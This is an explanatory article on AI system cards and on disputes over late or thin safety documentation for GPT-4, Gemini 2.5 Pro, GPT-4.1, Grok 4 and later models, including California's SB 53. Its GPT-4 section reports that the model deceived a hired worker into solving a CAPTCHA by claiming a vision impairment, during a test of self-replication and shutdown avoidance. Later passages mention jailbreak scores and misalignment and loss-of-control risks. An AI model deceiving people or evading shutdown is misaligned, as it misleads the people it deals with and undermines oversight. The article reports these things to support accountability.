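# System cards for frontier AI models and the disputes over late, thin or missing safety documentation

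## From model cards to system cards, and what the companies promised (2018 to 2024)

A system card is a document in which an AI company reports how it tested a new model for danger, what it found and what safeguards it added. Companies publish them mainly for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Some developers call the same document a model card, and journalists often call it a safety report. In the format's first years, companies published cards by choice. From 2023, several of them also promised governments that they would report on their new models. So when a card was late, thin or missing, much of the dispute was about what the company had promised.

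### The model card

System cards developed from model cards, a much shorter format. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone who releases a trained machine-learning model should attach a record of one or two pages. The proposal was a response to a series of failures that came to light only after the models were in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. Nothing in the products' documentation would have warned a buyer about this. Makers of electronic components ship datasheets that give performance under different test conditions, but machine learning had no equivalent.

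The proposed card has nine sections. The first two give basic details (who built the model, when, which version) and list intended and out-of-scope uses. The next five cover the factors that might change how well the model works, the metrics, the test data, the training data and the results. The last two cover ethical considerations and caveats.

Mitchell and colleagues' distinctive demand was that results be broken down by group and by condition, because an average can hide what a buyer needs to know. Their worked example is a model that detects smiles in photographs. It missed more real smiles among men than among women, and when it labelled an older man as smiling it was wrong unusually often. A single accuracy figure would show neither fault. Similarly, a face detector may work well in daylight and badly in a dim room. They also asked for results for combinations of groups, and cited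 a legal case to explain why. In 1976 Emma DeGraffenreid lost a suit against General Motors because the judges saw that the company hired women and hired Black people. But the women it hired were white secretaries and the Black people were men in the factory, so separate figures for each group did not show that a Black woman had no chance of being hired.

Mitchell and colleagues did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques in a model card, and where the training data is secret they asked only for basic facts about which groups it contains. They acknowledged that a card's value depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They recommended using outside audits and adversarial testing as well as cards.

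The format spread anyway. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) drew on 32,000 model cards and found that having a card had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model.

### From a model to a system

Unlike a single-purpose smile detector, a chatbot reaches the public as a trained model together with filters on its inputs and outputs, rules of use, monitoring, and staff who ban accounts. The same model can be fairly safe with all of this in place and dangerous without it. Documentation therefore has to state which version the testers had and which safeguards were switched on. It also has to cover what a determined person could do with the product that its makers never intended, which matters more than error rates on the intended task.

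In *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), an early use of the term, Meta pointed out that a card for a single model explains little because the same model can do different jobs in different systems. An image classifier, for example, might help flag harmful posts in one system and choose what to show people in another. Meta's pilot covered how Instagram ranks posts in its feed and was meant for ordinary users. Meta also warned that too much detail could help someone attack the system, a concern about system cards that has persisted since.

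A month later, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) gave the term "system card" a stricter meaning in *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems*. Their system card is the scorecard at the end of a formal audit, with 56 criteria in a grid that runs from data and code to the system as a whole. That meaning did not catch on. OpenAI took up the term for its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022, in a document headed "Risks and Limitations" but stored under the file name "system-card", as a link in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* shows. In OpenAI's version, the developer chooses the questions, runs or commissions the tests, and writes up the answers. Because the developer also decides what the document contains, an omission is much harder to prove than it would be with a fixed list of 56 criteria, where a missing item would be easy to spot.

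### The GPT-4 system card

The card that set the pattern for large language models came out with GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, bound into a technical report that Willison (2023) put at 98 pages. The main text of OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* takes up about thirty of those. It covers twelve areas of risk:

- false statements ("hallucinations") and users' overreliance on the model
- harmful content, bias and disinformation
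- weapons, cybersecurity and privacy
- risky emergent behaviour, such as seeking power or resources, and interactions with other systems
- effects on the economy and on the pace of the AI race

Much of the evidence came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave to find faults before release. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, when the model finished training, and ended up with more than fifty, from fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare. It noted that they were mostly highly educated and had ties to English-speaking Western countries, which probably shaped what they looked for. Their testing was also limited to early versions and precursors of the release version. The adversarial testing OpenAI reports for the release version was internal and took place on 10 March, four days before launch.

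The card compares two versions of GPT-4 throughout. "GPT-4-early" could follow instructions but had minimal safety training, and "GPT-4-launch" was the released product. In the paired examples, the early version typically helps with something like money laundering and the launch version declines. OpenAI said it had cherry-picked these examples, though in one of them the launch version still produces a thinly disguised antisemitic sentence. The headline 82% drop in the tendency to answer forbidden requests is relative to GPT-3.5, the previous model, so readers cannot use it to work out how much the safety training did for GPT-4.

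Some of the work was what is now called dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could give serious help with grave harm such as a biological or cyber attack. To see whether GPT-4 could help with weapons, red-teamers compared its answers with what they could find through ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without loss of accuracy. But its answers, especially long ones, were often too vague to use, and the testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. OpenAI concluded that access to the model alone was not enough for anyone to build a weapon. Outside cybersecurity experts found that GPT-4 could explain some software flaws but was poor at writing code to exploit them. The card does not name a result that would have stopped the launch.

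An outside nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), ran the best-known test, which examined whether GPT-4 could survive and spread without human help by earning money, copying itself to new servers and avoiding being shut down. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate to copies of itself. ARC then tested it on component tasks, such as carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person or hiring a human online for a small job. In one trial the model got a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, by claiming to have a vision impairment. ARC found the model ineffective at the overall task.

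ARC tested a weaker model than the one OpenAI sold, so it is unclear how reassuring this finding is. ARC never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved some relevant problems better, and it could not fine-tune the versions it did have. Readers know this only because OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI also wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the launch model.

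### What OpenAI kept back

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives detailed exam results, including scores on three levels of sommelier test, but omits the model's architecture and size, the hardware, the amount of computing power, the dataset construction and the training method. OpenAI said it was withholding these details because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

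The commercial reason is obvious, but the report doesn't explain the safety reason, and it isn't obvious how publishing, say, the number of parameters would hurt anybody. The system card comes closest to an argument. In it, OpenAI describes its fear of a race in which developers cut corners on safety. It had asked expert forecasters what would slow such a race, and they favoured a further six months' delay and a quieter launch. Withholding technical details might also slow a race by making it harder for competitors to catch up quickly. But OpenAI also had a commercial interest in withholding them, and because it gave the two reasons together, outsiders can't tell how much safety influenced the decision.

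Judged against the 2018 proposal, OpenAI is open to a more specific complaint about training data. Mitchell and colleagues allowed companies to protect proprietary data but still wanted them to disclose its basic make-up, because biases in a model often start there. OpenAI said very little about this beyond stating that the data was partly public and partly licensed and, in a footnote, that most of it was in English. In OpenAI's favour, the system card describes the safety part of the training at some length, including how a second copy of GPT-4 graded refusals against a written rubric. OpenAI also said it was committed to independent auditing and planned to share further technical details with third parties who could advise on how to weigh competition and safety against scientific openness. That would meet a regulator's needs better than a scientist's, and it left OpenAI to choose the third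 parties.

With GPT-4, OpenAI thus separated two kinds of disclosure that the model card had combined: how a company made a model and how it tested it. Researchers need details of how a model was made to explain its behavior, but rivals can use them to catch up. Test results help competitors less, and they are what users and governments most need to judge the danger. The split is defensible on those grounds, but it means outsiders must take more on trust. They could question the launch version themselves, but they could not rerun the comparison with GPT-4-early, which OpenAI did not release, or check the results against a known quantity of data and computing power. Governments later asked companies to promise reports on testing.

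### The promises of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists the companies by name. The sixth of the eight commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), concerns publishing reports. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced a second set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, with sixteen signatories. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

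| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | The same seven, plus Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, xAI, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute |
| xAI | Not among the first seven | Signed |
| Models covered | Generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" | General-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones |
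| What to publish | A report on each new significant public release, with safety evaluations, important limitations, societal risks and results of adversarial testing | A safety framework; each model's capabilities, limits and proper uses; how the company carries out its risk commitments; what part outsiders play |
| Deadline | None | The next AI summit, in France, for the framework; none for reports on models |
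| Exceptions | Dangerous-capability results that are not "responsible to publicly disclose" | Disclosure that would increase risk, or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit |
| Enforcement | None | None |

The White House text is the more useful of the two for judging whether a particular card is good enough, because it lists what a report should contain. But companies only "commit to publish reports", which "should include" the listed items. A company that publishes three thin pages has arguably kept the commitment but fallen short of the recommendation.

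The Seoul text repeats the heading of the White House promise almost word for word but drops the list. It adds the safety framework, a company's published rules on which risks it tests for, which results count as too dangerous, and what it must then do. Signatories also agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing risk, so a company could meet this commitment by saying that they don't.

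The exceptions also widened. In 2023 a company could withhold only dangerous-capability findings, and only on grounds of responsibility. By 2024 an international text included both of the reasons OpenAI had given for its silence about GPT-4, safety and competition, as acceptable grounds for withholding information. Withholding for commercial secrecy must pass a proportionality test, which the company itself applies. The grammar leaves unclear whether that test also covers the safety ground or whether any increase in risk is enough. Companies "should still share" what they cannot publish with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". The text leaves open which information they should share, with which actors and when, a question Belfield (2025) examines in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*.

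The White House text's numbered commitment on reports sets no deadline, but critics of late reports have one decent argument from the preamble. It gives companies a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public", and explains that this means testing them and making the results public. Read strictly, this means companies should publish the results before launch. A report that arrives two months late therefore breaks the spirit of the text more clearly than its letter.

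Neither text provides for penalties, an inspector or a complaints procedure. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" and said that real protection would need new laws. The companies meant their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The commitments do not specify whether a state law such as California's SB 53 would end them.

Whether a model is covered depends on the meaning of "the current industry frontier". The White House illustrates the phrase with models from mid-2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, nearly every serious model since then is covered. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) interprets it as the day of release. On that reading, a model that only ties with the best one available is not covered, and a company in second place owes no report.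 The Seoul definition closes that gap by including models that match the leaders, but it does not specify who measures this or on what. The word "overall" adds to the ambiguity, since a model can lead in mathematics and trail in writing. For Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, the newsletter Transformer relied on Google's own claim that the model was "state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks". That is a fair way to hold a company to its marketing, though leading on many benchmarks is not quite the same as being more powerful overall.

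The word "significant" is odder, because a model more powerful than everything on the market would seem to be significant already. Either the word adds nothing, or it lets a company exempt an update it considers minor.

"Public release" is the term most open to interpretation. It plainly excludes a model that only a company's own staff use. But the White House text does not settle whether it covers a preview labeled "experimental", as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, or a model offered only to software developers, as with GPT-4.1. xAI, which makes Grok 4, signed in Seoul but was not among the seven companies at the White House, so a complaint about Grok 4 has to rest mainly on the Seoul text, which lacks the list.

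## Three disputed releases of 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 with no model card or other safety report. By many accounts it was then the best AI model in the world. Transformer noted that Google's announcement never used the word "safety", and called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory. Within four months, OpenAI had launched GPT-4.1 and xAI had launched Grok 4, also without model cards. The three companies gave different reasons and later published very different amounts of safety documentation.

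### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a late card, then a thin one

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google opens an "experimental" version to the public, with no card |
| 2 April | A spokesperson says testing came before release and a report will follow |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card |
| 9 May | Google updates the card, which now has 17 pages and includes dangerous-capability results |
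| 17 June | Google declares the model generally available; its technical report bears the same date |
| 29 August | Fortune reports an open letter from 60 UK lawmakers |

Google's first defence, which a spokesperson gave to Nolan and Kahn on 2 April, was that the model had gone through "pre-release testing" and that documentation was "forthcoming". According to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), Google considered the March version "experimental" and planned to publish the card at a later stage.

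Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* on 16 April 2025. It has seven numbered pages (the press counted six), and about two concern safety. The rest cover other topics, including training chips and benchmark scores. The safety results are five figures from automated tests, each given as a change from Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model. Two of the figures show that answers broke Google's content rules 3.6 percentage points less often for text prompts and 4.2 points less often for prompts with images. Google left out the underlying rates, so readers can't tell whether text violations fell from 5% to about 1% or from 40% to about 36%.

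The card's only mention of grave harms is one line in a list of evaluation types, which names Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework but gives no results. Google promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon", and a full technical report once the model was generally available.

In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who called the documentation "meager". Bankston thought the gaps suggested that Google had not finished its safety testing before release, and perhaps still hadn't. Another possible explanation, he said, was a new policy of withholding results until a model reached all users. He also worried about Google's plan to publish a full report only "once per model family". Versions fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity can behave quite differently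 from the base model, and they might never get results of their own.

Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project were also disappointed by how sparse the card was, Gülen (2025) reported in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*. Gülen also relayed a complaint that the card did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework. The card does mention it, in that one line, but a weaker version of the complaint still holds because Google disclosed only that it ran such tests, not what it found.

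The April card covers perhaps half of the White House list. It includes some safety evaluations and a sentence on general limitations such as hallucination, but no results from adversarial testing, no discussion of bias or fairness, and nothing on dangerous capabilities. Google published its dangerous-capability findings within weeks, so the list's exception for results that would be irresponsible to disclose can't explain why the card omits them. Google could still answer that the list only covers what reports "should" include. The card does better on Seoul's looser terms, since it covers capabilities, limits and suitable uses, but it includes no explanation of what part outsiders played, if any.

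Google had added the missing results by 9 May at the latest. The updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) explains that the framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards, and lower alert thresholds that serve as early warnings. Google found Gemini 2.5 Pro below every critical level. In cybersecurity, though, the model crossed the alert threshold for the level at which it would cut the cost of major attacks by a factor of ten or more. The March version solved 4 of 12 challenges designed for an experienced professional. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its safeguards. This was probably Google's most useful finding for people who defend computer networks, but the public had been using the model for at least three weeks, and possibly six, before Google published it.

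The update also showed how little readers could rely on the April figures. For the same March version, the improvement on image prompts shrank from 4.2 points to 0.8, while the improvement on text prompts roughly doubled. By June, Google was reporting a 1.8% increase in violations on image prompts for a later version. Google said that it had changed its tests, so the figures were not comparable, and that a manual review had found mostly false positives and minor cases. That is plausible, but the tests are private, so nobody outside Google can rerun them.

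Google made the model generally available on 17 June, as Doshi (2025) announced in *We’re expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models*. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), has the same date, so Google kept its promise to publish a full report at general availability. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, wrote that the longer report appeared in late June, "months after the full version was released". This conflicts with the dates on Google's pages, unless "full version" means the March release, which came twelve weeks before the report. Whether the report came soon enough depends on whether a "preview" open to the public counts as a release.

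The harm a model can do depends on who can use it and how, whether or not it is called a preview. People could already use the Gemini 2.5 Pro preview through Google AI Studio, and Google was offering it widely to American college students. Google does have a case that a preview doesn't count as a release, since it replaced the March version in May and again in June, and a full report on each would have gone out of date quickly. But Google itself spoke of a release. Its spokesperson referred to tests done "before the model was released", and the April card credited an internal council with "release decisions". The generally available model also had "no changes" from the preview of 5 June, according to Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025) in *Gemini 2.5*, so Google only removed the word "preview" on 17 June.

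In their letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, the UK lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. They asked the company to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, to publish safety evaluations on a set timetable, and to name each model's outside testers and the dates of their tests. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its checks on Gemini 2.5 had included testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

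The letter's case is weak on lateness, because the Seoul text sets no deadline for model reports, but stronger on outside testing. Signatories had promised to explain what part outsiders played, and in April Google did not answer when reporters asked whether the British or American government institutes had examined the model. The June report spends about three pages on the work of several external groups but names none of them, mentioning only "a government body". If Google did break its Seoul commitment on outside testing, the June report had partly fixed that before the letter came out.

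### GPT-4.1: no card

OpenAI and Meta had similar lapses that spring. OpenAI had published the system card for Deep Research, its web-research agent, weeks after launch, though it gave Transformer some information about testing when asked. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's. OpenAI declined to write a card for GPT-4.1.

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, for software developers only (Willison, *GPT-4.1*, 2025). A spokesperson said there would be no separate system card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI said this was because its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. It released those two models, with a safety report, on 16 April.

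Readers can check this claim against published scores. In the table below, the scores for OpenAI's models come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, and the rest come from Google's April card. The companies' test set-ups differ, so small differences in scores mean little.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | 33.2% | 54.6% | 49.3% | 70.3% | 63.8% |
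| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 46.0% | 66.3% | 77.2% | 78.2% | 84.0% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.1% | 48.1% | 87.3% | 61.3% | 92.0% |

OpenAI's reason is sound if "the current industry frontier" in the White House text means the frontier on release day. GPT-4.1 trailed the best models by a wide margin in science and mathematics, and by a smaller one in programming. It also falls outside the Seoul definition, because it didn't match the most advanced models. It did set a record on a long-video benchmark, and OpenAI advertised it as "a leading model for coding", but neither makes a model more powerful overall. If the text instead fixes the frontier at July 2023, GPT-4.1 is covered and OpenAI should have published a report. The accusation of a broken promise is therefore much weaker against OpenAI than against Google.

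Kahn and Nolan raised an objection that applies whether or not GPT-4.1 counts as a frontier model. When OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o, it found some risks, all below the level at which it would have considered the model unsafe to release. GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4o, and much more capable on some tests. Without a report, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether its risks had crossed that level.

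OpenAI's best answer would be that it evaluated o3, a stronger model, so a good result there should also cover GPT-4.1. I think this is only partly convincing, because a model can be weaker overall and still be stronger at the skill a particular attacker needs. GPT-4.1, for example, beat o3-mini at software engineering but did much worse at mathematics. It could also take in up to a million tokens at once, enough for a large codebase, compared with 128,000 for GPT-4o. A page or two on what OpenAI had tested and what it had inferred from other models would have addressed most of these concerns.

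In May OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to paying ChatGPT users and made a smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, the default small model for everyone, including free users. Michelle Pokrass, a research lead at OpenAI, said the company had planned to keep the model for developers but changed its mind because users asked for it. After that, OpenAI could no longer defend the claim that GPT-4.1 wasn't a "public release". Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, now argued that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and did not surpass o3 in intelligence. His argument was better than the label alone because he identified the changes that would call for new safety work, but he didn't address the gains since GPT-4o.

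OpenAI also launched a Safety Evaluations Hub, a website with test scores for its models. VentureBeat reported the scores for GPT-4.1, on scales where 1 is best:

- 0.99 for avoiding unsafe answers to standard harmful requests, and 0.86 on harder ones
- 0.96 against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) collected from people
- 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic set of jailbreaks, behind GPT-4o mini and o3

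The other scores VentureBeat reported cover factual accuracy and how the model handles conflicting instructions. These results were useful, and a web page that OpenAI can update may suit a minor model better than a long document. But the results mostly measure whether the model refuses. A dangerous-capability evaluation would measure how much it could help an attacker once it stops refusing, which was the more pressing question given its score of 0.23 on one family of attacks.

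### Grok 4: no card at launch

xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card, and its representatives did not answer when Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether one existed. The timing was poor. An earlier version of Grok had just made headlines by praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI had apologised.

The best-known criticism came from employees of two competitors. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". He objected that there was no system card or information on dangerous-capability tests, and that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless". He conceded that Google and OpenAI had problems too, but said they at least did some safety assessment before deployment and documented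 it, while "xAI does not". Al-Sibai quotes both at length in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*, including Barak's admission that he had been reluctant to post because he worked for a competitor.

Both men's employers stood to gain from a rival's embarrassment, and OpenAI had itself skipped a system card three months earlier. But anyone could check their main complaint, that xAI had published no safety documentation. They couldn't tell from outside whether xAI had run tests. Barak wrote only that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. Marks went further, writing "xAI does not", but in the same criticism he wondered "what evals they ran", which implies that xAI had run some.

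Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, called it "false" that the company had run no dangerous-capability evaluations, but he gave no results. He too had an interest in the matter, though he was better placed than Barak or Marks to know whether xAI had run them.

xAI published a model card for Grok 4 dated 20 August 2025, about six weeks after the launch. It covers the model's resistance to misuse, tendencies such as deception and sycophancy, and its knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could serve an attacker.

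Only the Seoul commitments applied to xAI. It could have invoked their exceptions for risk or commercial secrecy in July, but there is no sign that it did. The commitments set no deadline, so xAI could claim in August that it had complied. It took six weeks to publish its card, twice as long as Google took to publish its first. But unlike Google's, xAI's card covered dangerous capabilities from the start.

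### Untested, unpublished or late

When a company releases a model without a system card, outsiders can't tell on launch day whether it skipped the safety tests, ran them and withheld the results, or hasn't finished writing the card. Skipping the tests is the worst case, because then the company doesn't know the danger either. If it withholds the results, its own staff can still act on them. Results published late help later users and researchers, but not anyone deciding whether to adopt the model at launch.

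The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was indisputably late, and there is also reason to doubt that all the important testing came before release. On 2 April the spokesperson mentioned "development evaluations" and "assurance evaluations", which in the April card are checks on things like content rules, but did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework. In the April card, Google included framework tests in a list of work done "prior to release". In the May version, Google dropped that phrase, moved the framework out of the list, and wrote that evaluations of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, "gave us confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach" the critical levels.

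The edits suggest that Google released the model partly on the basis of its predecessor's results and finished testing the new one for dangerous capabilities afterwards, though they may only be tidying. Google's framework allows it to rely on a predecessor's results because the alert thresholds are set low enough that a model which stays under them should have no dangerous successor before the next round of tests. But the framework also calls for fresh tests after an exceptional jump in capability, and in June Google reported "marked improvements across the board" over Gemini 2.0 Pro. The evidence on outside testing is firmer. According to the June report, the external groups worked mainly on the preview of 6 May, six weeks after the public got access, and did not test the final version. Bankston's suspicion was therefore at least partly right.

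The evidence suggests that OpenAI left some GPT-4.1 test results unpublished, but it can't rule out that some tests were never run. OpenAI explained why it would not write a system card, but that explanation doesn't establish whether it tested the model for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published the refusal and jailbreak scores a month after developers got the model.

Hendrycks's statement and the August card both suggest that xAI tested Grok 4 and published the results late, which counts against the harsher version of Marks's criticism. They don't establish that the tests were finished by launch or were any good. Within days of the launch, ordinary users found that Grok 4 searched for Elon Musk's opinions before responding on political subjects. When asked for its surname, it searched the web and answered "MechaHitler". xAI fixed both faults by changing the model's instructions. Either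 xAI's testing had missed them, or xAI had known about them and launched anyway.

The exact testing dates that the UK lawmakers requested would have settled much of this. If Google and xAI had published the test date and model version with each result, readers could have seen what each company knew on launch day.

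## Documentation becomes a legal duty: California's SB 53 and the accusations of 2026

On 1 January 2026, California began requiring companies to publish a safety report on each new frontier model. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is much narrower than a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. A California Assembly committee analysis called SB 53's approach "very light-touch". Companies still write most of their own safety rules, but the law requires them to follow the rules they publish.

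### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The definition is clearer than the "current industry frontier" of the White House commitments, because a model that trails its rivals still counts if its training used enough computing power. But outsiders often can't check whether a model meets the threshold, since a company may keep the figure secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. The legislature seems to have seen this problem, since it told the state's Department of Technology to consider, when recommending changes to the definitions, whether anyone besides the developer can verify who falls under them.

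The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The law does not cover much of what a typical system card contains, such as bias and hallucination.

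A large developer has to produce four kinds of document:

| Document | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | Review at least once a year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Transparency report on a model | The public | Before or at deployment |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
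| Reports of critical safety incidents | The same office, exempt from public-records requests | Within 15 days of discovery |

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow from them, and its use of outside assessors. The legislature did not set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards should be. But a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so whatever it writes in it becomes binding.

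The transparency report includes basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments they made under their frameworks, the results, the extent of outside involvement and any other steps they took to follow those frameworks. A system card that contains all this counts as the report.

Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Under that definition, a large developer could not do what Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was to open a preview to the public and publish the safety results weeks later. Updates are harder to judge because a new report is due for a "substantially modified" model, and each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides when a change is substantial.

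SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a large developer's compliance with its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Companies may redact their documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify what they removed as far as those concerns allow. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue to impose these penalties, so a watchdog that thinks it has found a violation can do little beyond publicising it.

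Gallagher notes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that New York's RAISE Act also requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and that the EU's Code of Practice places similar duties on companies that sign it. Under the New York law, incident reports go to the state. Under the EU Code, the full framework and the report on each model go to the European Commission's AI Office, while the public may get only summaries.

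### GPT-5.3-Codex and the "ambiguous" safeguard

The first accusation came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety rules. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that the rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment (such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research) and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

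If that is right, OpenAI broke the requirement to comply with its own framework. Its public statements may also be a problem. According to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, OpenAI said in the system card's introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards". But on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified in the card that the wording was intended to require the extra safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI had found through proxy tests and internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy.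 But it said it had no definitive way to measure this, and the Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous tasks.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that the AI commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same view.

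If OpenAI honestly meant the narrower rule all along, the statute's good-faith exception could protect it against a claim that it made misleading statements, but not against a claim that it failed to follow its framework. The second claim would depend on what the framework required, and it is an open question whether a court would hold unclear wording against the company that wrote it.

OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute, because SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Instead, OpenAI explained its narrower reading of its framework in the system card for the first model that the stricter reading would have applied to. The company was therefore interpreting its own rule when it had the most to gain from leniency, though this doesn't prove that it invented the narrower reading.

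### Deep Think: a new model or an old one?

On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer reasoning before it answers. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google commits in its Frontier Safety Framework to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

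The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. After a follow-up question, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations", which supported its decision to launch. Seven days after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on a new model, so for seven days people were using an unannounced frontier model while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

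The inference is plausible, but the timing is only circumstantial evidence. Comparing the two scores also exaggerates how much the underlying model may have changed, because one comes from a mode with extra time to think and the other from the ordinary model. Google still has a problem, because its framework refers to an increase in performance, whatever the cause. Even if Deep Think was still Gemini 3 Pro underneath, users had access to something that performed far better on at least one demanding test.

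Google's second answer suggests that it did run new tests, so the main issue would be publication. The relevant clause of SB 53 required a new report at launch only if the update was a substantial modification. If Deep Think was running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the report was a week late, and Google's first answer would also need to be examined under the ban on misleading statements.

### The missing risk tiers

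In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its official framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It covers four kinds of risk:

- cyber offense
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model

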